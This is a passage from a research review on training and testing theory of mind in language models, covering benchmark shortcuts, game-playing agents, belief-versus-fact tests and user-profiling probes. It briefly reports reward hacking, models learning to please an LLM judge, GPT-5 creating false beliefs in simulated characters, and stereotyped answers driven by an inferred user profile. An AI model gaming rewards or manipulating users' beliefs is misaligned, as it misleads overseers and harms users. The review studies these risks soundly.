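Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested transfer more strictly in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 questions from each dataset. They tested the seven models on OpenToM, which none had trained on, and on FANToM's list questions, which use familiar conversations but ask for a list of everyone who knows a given piece of information. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

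| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (told to reason step by step) | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on the kinds of question it had trained on and hardly at all on anything else. The model trained on FANToM even became slightly worse at listing who knew what in the same kind of conversation. The untrained model's score of 27% was well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so training may have done little more than reverse a preference for the wrong option, although Sarangi and Salam included true-belief and factual questions to discourage this.

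They also trained models on particular orders of Hi-ToM question. The last row of this table is a calculation for comparison, explained below.

| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Order 4 only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| *Rule that ignores the names* | *at least 20* | *at least 40* | *at least 60* | *at least 80* |

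After training, the model did best on the questions that had been hardest. Sarangi and Salam suspect that it exploited patterns in the stories but do not identify them. One possibility is a rule that ignores the names in the question and always answers with the place where the object was when the first of the five characters left. In a single-room story without misleading claims, this answer is right whenever the question names that character. If the names are random, that happens in 80% of fourth-order questions, which name four of the five characters, but in only 20% of first-order ones. The rule is also right if the object did not move before the first of the named characters left, so it would score somewhat higher than these figures. The model trained only on fourth-order questions had similar results, including the fall on first-order questions from 65.8% to 35.0%.

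### Training on data that passed the audit

Zhong and colleagues audited eight datasets and found that simple rules answer most of the questions in four of them. To compare what models learn from datasets that fail and pass the audit, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM, which failed, and separately on OpenToM, which passed. They used supervised training and two forms of reinforcement learning, one with reasoning traces and one in which the model had to answer immediately.

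| Training method | ExploreToM, after training on it | Hi-ToM, after training on ExploreToM | OpenToM, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| Supervised | 95.8 | 34.2 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no traces | 96.1 | 34.0 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with traces | 94.3 | 35.3 | 89.1 |

All three methods raised the ExploreToM score to about 95% but lowered the Hi-ToM score by at least eight points. On OpenToM, reinforcement learning with traces and supervised training both got 95% of first-order questions right, but reinforcement learning with traces did better on second-order questions (88% against 77%) and on questions about attitudes, such as how Matthew feels when Grant moves his bananas (76% against 65%). Reinforcement learning without traces left the attitude score at 36%, where it had started. On the ToMATO conversations, reinforcement learning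 with traces had a smaller advantage over supervised training, at 90.0% against 87.9%.

The next table shows how well the training on OpenToM transferred.

| Test | No training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM stories moved to a hospital, museum or airport | 46.3 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Second-order OpenToM, after training on first-order only | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
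| OpenToM stories with a decisive fact reversed | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |

For the third test, GPT-5 changed a few words, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed too. A model that relied on some other feature of the story would tend to repeat its old answer. The scores imply that, after the change, the model trained with traces was still right on at least 79% of the stories it had originally got right, and the supervised model on at least 59%.

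The first three tests stay close to the training material, since the hospital stories keep the logic of the originals. ToMATO is the most demanding test because its stories, questions and answers all differ from OpenToM's. The gain there was only three points, but the supervised model lost eleven. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is harder to interpret because most of its questions can be answered with simple rules.

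### Does cleaner data explain the conflict?

Every dataset that Lu and colleagues used for training or testing later failed the audit, as did all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that models trained on questions up to third order scored about 94% on fourth-order ones. They differ mainly in which dataset they used to test for transfer. Lu and colleagues used ToMi, whose stories closely resemble Hi-ToM's, while Sarangi and Salam used OpenToM. Data quality explains this part of the conflict well.

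It is less certain that cleaner data explains why Zhong and colleagues found transfer and Sarangi and Salam did not. Zhong and colleagues tested their ExploreToM-trained model on Hi-ToM but their OpenToM-trained model on other datasets, so their comparison changes both the training data and the test. They also used 2,800 OpenToM questions, about three times as many as Sarangi and Salam took from each dataset, and adjusted the parameters in much larger steps. A better experiment would train one model on each kind of data, using equal amounts and the same settings, and test both on ToMATO.

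Reinforcement learning's six-point advantage over supervised training on OpenToM does not show that it is the better method in general. The supervised model learned only from answers, and reinforcement learning without reasoning traces did worse than supervised training. A general claim would need a comparison with supervised training on well-written reasoning, which Zhong and colleagues left out because such reasoning is expensive to collect.

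None of the three studies trained a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how the same training would affect a larger one. Even among small models, size may matter less than Lu and colleagues suggest. Reasoning collapsed in their models with up to 3 billion parameters, but Zhong and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 83% on OpenToM with traces and 60% without. A small model may stop writing out its reasoning only when a simple rule works just as well.

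Tests on unfamiliar formats are also scarce. The list questions in FANToM revealed a failure that its ordinary questions had not, and nobody has given the model trained on OpenToM a comparable test. Zhong and colleagues stopped at second-order beliefs because they found no higher-order dataset without shortcuts. You and colleagues have written questions in which each level of belief depends on a different event, and these could serve as such a dataset.

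Both teams also had other language models rate the reasoning, but the ratings are hard to trust. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score traces from 0 to 1 on fourth-order questions. GPT-4o's traces averaged 0.727 and the trained 7B model's averaged 0.717, although GPT-4o got 46% of the questions right and the trained model got 94.5%. If the ratings measured sound reasoning, GPT-4o should not have been wrong so much more often. In the other study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the model trained on ExploreToM. Its score for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, but its score for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8, presumably because a trace with almost no reasoning contains little that could be wrong.

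Another way to check a trace is to give it to a different model. When Lu and colleagues gave the trained model's traces to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. The traces clearly helped, but an earlier sentence may sometimes have given the answer away. Three PhD students read the mistakes of Zhong and colleagues' best models and found that about half came from losing track of the person or object in question. In about 15%, the reasoning was right but the model chose the wrong option. Zhong and colleagues also added a reward for correctly stating whose belief is in question at each level and whom it is about. This raised the OpenToM score only slightly, from 89.1% to 90.6%, but it is one way to reward part of the reasoning as well as the answer.

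### Training with other players

All of this trains literal theory of mind, because the model only answers questions about other people. To train functional theory of mind, researchers can reward a model for how well it does in a game or conversation.

The obvious way to train a model on a game is to reward it for winning. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, using six games in which players hide their roles or other information. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers have to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Rewarding only wins was unreliable. The model's side won about 88% of Werewolf games at the best point in training but only 38% at the end. A win depends on dozens of messages and votes, many of them by other players, so it is weak evidence that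 any particular move was good. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) addresses the same problem in conversations by rewarding each utterance separately.

The Assassin role in the game Avalon was an exception. The evil side can still win at the end if its Assassin correctly names Merlin, a good player who secretly knows who is evil. A model that always played the Assassin improved steadily with winning as its only reward. It learned to give short, agreeable replies during the game and save its effort for the final guess. Winning was a useful reward for this role because it depended largely on a single inference about another player.

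Zhang and colleagues then rewarded models directly for these skills. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for working out which side each Avalon player was on, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In another experiment, other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading the model's message, and the reward depended on whether the vote went the way the model was told to steer it. The success rate rose by 11 to 21 percentage points across five models.

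Finally, they combined rewards for reading other players and for influencing them in full games of Werewolf. The trained model controlled every villager, and its win rate in nine-player games rose from about 10% to at least 95%. It then played 100 games against each of nine other models, which controlled the wolves, and won between 72% and 96% of them. This is good evidence that the training improved play against new opponents. It is weaker evidence of better reasoning about minds, because the villagers were all copies of the same model and may have learned to vote together by habit. They scored only 0.52 to 0.64 at identifying the wolves, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Putting one trained villager among untrained ones would show how much of the success depends on shared habits.

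*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToMAgent, a method that trains a model on conversations between people with different goals. In one, two campers have a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The model writes two guesses about what the campers think and feel, and two possible replies for each guess. The researchers simulate up to four more turns after each reply, and another model scores how far both campers achieved their goals. The researchers then fine-tune the first model on the guesses and replies that led to the best results.

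On difficult scenarios, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average goal score from 5.26 to 6.32 out of 10. The untrained model scored 5.86 when prompted to write down mental states before replying, and training only on replies gave 5.70. Training only on mental states gave 6.30, so nearly all of the gain came from that part. However, these conversations were between two copies of the same model. With untrained partners of four sizes, the trained model beat the prompted one by 0.15 to 0.55 points with three and did no better with the fourth. A 3-billion-parameter version did better with two partners and worse with the other two.

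Hwang and colleagues chose guesses about a partner that led to good conversations, whether or not the guesses were true. For example, a model negotiating with another camper may make a good offer because it assumes the camper is cold and open to compromise, even if the camper is neither. Comparing the guesses with the partner's private goal would show whether the model had also become better at understanding its partner.

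The choice of judge raises a similar doubt about *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which had one model play everyone in a conversation and rewarded it at the end according to GPT-5's ratings. The trained model scored higher than both the original and a model trained with Sotopia-RL, especially on seeking compromise, which the reward did not directly include. But a version of GPT-5 also judged the final test, so the model may partly have learned to produce text that GPT-5 rates highly. The paper also reports reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

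Ramesh and colleagues also used ratings by language models in their Hanabi study. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recorded games in which language models had rated the possible moves. Its Hanabi score rose by up to 156%, to within three points of o4-mini's. It also improved by 11 percentage points on a cooperative group guessing game. The question-and-answer studies mostly failed to find this kind of transfer. However, the model also gained 6.4 points on a test of reasoning about the order of events, so it may just have become better at following long records.

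*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) comes closest to testing which part of theory of mind helps a model act. It describes supervised training to infer the other negotiator's private preferences and predict their next move. Accuracy on the next move rose by about 30 percentage points, and accuracy on preferences reached 63% to 71%. Across the trained models, better deals correlated with more accurate prediction of moves but not with more accurate inference of preferences. The correlation doesn't prove that better predictions caused the better deals, but it suggests that a model can infer the other negotiator's preferences without being able to use them.

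## Evidence from models working with people

In a negotiation experiment, researchers can check a model's guess about the other side's preferences because they assigned those preferences. With a real user, they usually have nothing to check a guess against. Suppose somebody writes to a chatbot, "My bread won't rise, so I keep using hotter water." This person presumably thinks that heat helps yeast and doesn't know that very hot water kills it, but the model has to infer this from one sentence. The model also can't see the kitchen, whereas the story of Sally and Anne includes everything the reader needs.

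One advantage of conversations over stories is that the model can ask questions and the user can object. But silence is hard to interpret, since a user who leaves without complaining may have got a good answer or may have given up. Researchers have had to simplify to get results they can score. Some have the user state the belief outright, some study traits that are easy to verify, such as age, and others measure only how well the person and the model perform together.

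### Acknowledging a false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argued in *Belief in the Machine* that research on theory of mind had overlooked the more basic question of whether models can distinguish facts, beliefs and knowledge. In November 2025, they published results for 24 models on their benchmark, KaBLE. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, they built it from 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine, half of them true and half altered to be false, and used these in 13 tasks. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same sentence. The right answer is yes, whether or not the sentence is true.

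GPT-4o's accuracy at confirming a belief the user had stated fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often corrected the user instead of confirming the belief. On average, the newer models correctly identified 95% of false beliefs held by a third person, but only 62.6% of those stated as "I believe".

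Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) compares older and newer models. The table shows how much less often the models acknowledged false beliefs than true ones.

| Models | "I believe that…" | "Mary believes that…" |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models rarely made this mistake about Mary, but they made it about the user almost as often as older models did. So they could report that someone holds a false belief, and their difficulty was specific to beliefs stated in the first person.

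The senior author, James Zou, concludes in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. A more modest explanation is that they misunderstood the question. People don't normally need to ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so a model might take the question to mean "Am I right?" This explanation also fits the drop in Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs, from 94.2% to 63.6%, when the question became "Do I *really* believe that?" Dolan reports the drop as a possible sign of superficial pattern matching, but in ordinary English, adding "really" invites the listener to question the belief.

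### Answering a different question

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation on ten open models by replacing "believe" with 18 different expressions in the same sentences. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. This reversal makes sense if models tend to correct users who are wrong, because a user who doubts a true claim is wrong.

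The models' written reasoning points the same way. In a sample of 9,000 answers, 43% checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these answers were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. This is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also added a sentence to the prompt that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. For "believe" and three similar expressions, average accuracy on false claims was:

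- 48.3% with no added sentence
- 37.2% when the model had to check facts
- 56.8% when it was free to check them or not
- 80.7% when it was told that fact-checking was not its job

All three sentences also included a reminder that the question was about the user's stated belief. That reminder may explain why accuracy rose even when the model was free to check facts, but it can't explain the further rise to 80.7%, because it was the same in both prompts.

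The averages hide large differences between models. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers with "I believe" for five of the ten.

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

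Some models hardly have the problem, and a newer or larger model isn't necessarily better. Qwen 3.5 came out in 2026, a year after Gemma 3, and the larger of the two Qwen models did much worse than the smaller one. Adding one sentence nearly removes the problem in all five models, so they seem to have the ability but often answer a different question from the one asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar weakness in the story about the mouldy Pringles, where it predicted Mary's behaviour far better after a reminder of what she knew.

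Nguyen and Salim also tried to stop the models from fact-checking by reducing their internal attention to the claim while they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and lowered accuracy at recognising false claims only from 83% to 80%. Of the other nine models, eight changed little and one got slightly worse.

They did not test any of the leading commercial models. Wang and colleagues, whose automated system found "belief heads" in Pythia, gave three of these models multiple-choice questions about stated false beliefs. GPT-5.4 correctly reported the belief 49.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.3%, although all three almost always had the facts right. This suggests that the problem persisted into 2026. But the researchers describe the questions as stress tests, and the published scores don't separate the user's beliefs from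 those of James and Mary, so we can't tell from them whether models still treat the two differently.

A good reply to the baker would recognise that they have been using hotter water to help the yeast, then explain why it doesn't work. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the management researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré recommends this order, in which the system first registers what the person believes and then checks it if appropriate. A multiple-choice test can't measure how often models do this, because it accepts only one option. A model that fails the test might still write the baker a helpful answer. Telling models never to check facts would be a poor remedy, since Nguyen and Salim warn that it could suppress corrections users need.

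### The profile a chat model forms

Users also reveal things about themselves without stating them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for this information inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from 2023. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They fitted linear probes to predict these traits from LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal state. On conversations not used to fit the probes, the best ones were right 94% to 98% of the time.

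Those probes read the model's state after the researchers had added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is". The added words might have led the model to infer something it would not otherwise have inferred. But a second set of probes, which read the state at the end of the user's own message, was right 91% to 96% of the time, so the information was present without the added words.

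To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers pushed its internal state towards one trait or its opposite and compared the replies. They asked 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the traits in 93% to 100% of cases. Some changes were worrying, as when a user asked how to get to Hawaii. The model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. Because the researchers chose how hard to push, these results show that the profile can affect replies, but not how much it does in ordinary use.

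The researchers then built a dashboard that showed users the model's profile of them during a chat and let them change it. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the profile was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model had taken him for a woman. Nobody had altered the profile before this happened, which is some evidence that the profile affects replies even when users don't change it. Three participants found that they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

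A profile like this is not yet theory of mind, because age and education are not mental states. They may help a model guess what somebody knows, but two retired teachers can have different beliefs about yeast. Zou warns that a model that profiles its user may rely on stereotypes and misjudge what the person needs. For example, a person with little money who is planning a trip to Hawaii may still want to know about direct flights.

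The more recent *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains models on conversations with simulated users, then uses separate sets of benchmarks to test how well they apply what a user has told them and how well they track what somebody knows. A model could do well on the first set by remembering that a user is vegetarian, without working out anything the user believes.

### The person's theory of mind

People who work with a chatbot also have to model it. Someone who wants help with a puzzle has to judge what information the chatbot already has, what else it needs and where it is likely to go wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems alone and with a language model. Their statistical method estimates the difficulty of each problem and each person's ability together, and gives each person one score for working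 alone and another for working with a model.

Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23. People who solved problems better alone still did best overall, but weaker solvers gained the most. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with a model, but not when working alone. The quality of the model's replies also varied with a person's moment-to-moment perspective-taking.

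People with good theory of mind did better with the model but not alone, which suggests that they weren't simply cleverer. The moment-to-moment result also makes it less likely that the link comes only from a stable trait such as education. It could still come from interest in the problem, since someone who is paying attention may both explain more to the model and use its replies better. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to training in giving the model information it lacks.

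These results are about the person's theory of mind, not the model's. A model could reply better to a clear explanation without representing anything about the person who wrote it. The gains of 29 and 23 points also don't show that either model understood its users, because people can gain just by copying a correct answer.

### Better help, manipulation and trust

Zou points out that helping somebody involves understanding what they believe, which is the main argument for giving models better theory of mind. A model that did this well should also cause fewer misunderstandings, because it would detect when a user's question is based on a mistake.

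The same ability could help a model to manipulate people. A model that knows the baker trusts hot water could correct the mistake, or use it to sell them a special kettle. In tests by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 was better than people at creating false beliefs in simulated characters. Unlike real customers, those characters couldn't ask a friend or look it up, so we can't infer from the result how easily a model could mislead users.

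A model can threaten users' privacy even if nobody tries to manipulate them, because it can infer things they never chose to reveal. Seven of the 19 people who used the dashboard were concerned about privacy, and some worried that advertisers would use their profiles. But several also preferred having a profile they could see and correct over having a hidden one.

The dashboard study hints at how misplaced trust could arise. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had profiled them, but a model that correctly guesses that a user is a 25-year-old graduate may still give wrong information about flights. Seeing the profile also made some people trust the chatbot less, because it exposed stereotyped answers.

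Few observations of deployed systems separate the effects of theory of mind from other causes of these benefits and harms. Someone who knows that very hot water kills yeast could help the baker without considering what the baker believes. A chatbot may persuade people because it writes well, or seem perceptive because it has stored their earlier conversations. Satisfaction ratings and sales figures combine the effects of all these causes. The studies described here don't solve this problem either, because they used multiple-choice questions, a small trial of a prototype and set reasoning problems instead of everyday use.

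A field experiment could separate them by changing only the model's estimate of what the user believes. Users would first say what they think about a problem, which would provide the missing record of their actual beliefs. The same model, with the same knowledge and stored data, would then be given a correct summary of the user's beliefs when answering some users and a summary of somebody else's when answering others. If the first group understood the problem better afterwards, the improvement would have to come from the model's use of their beliefs.
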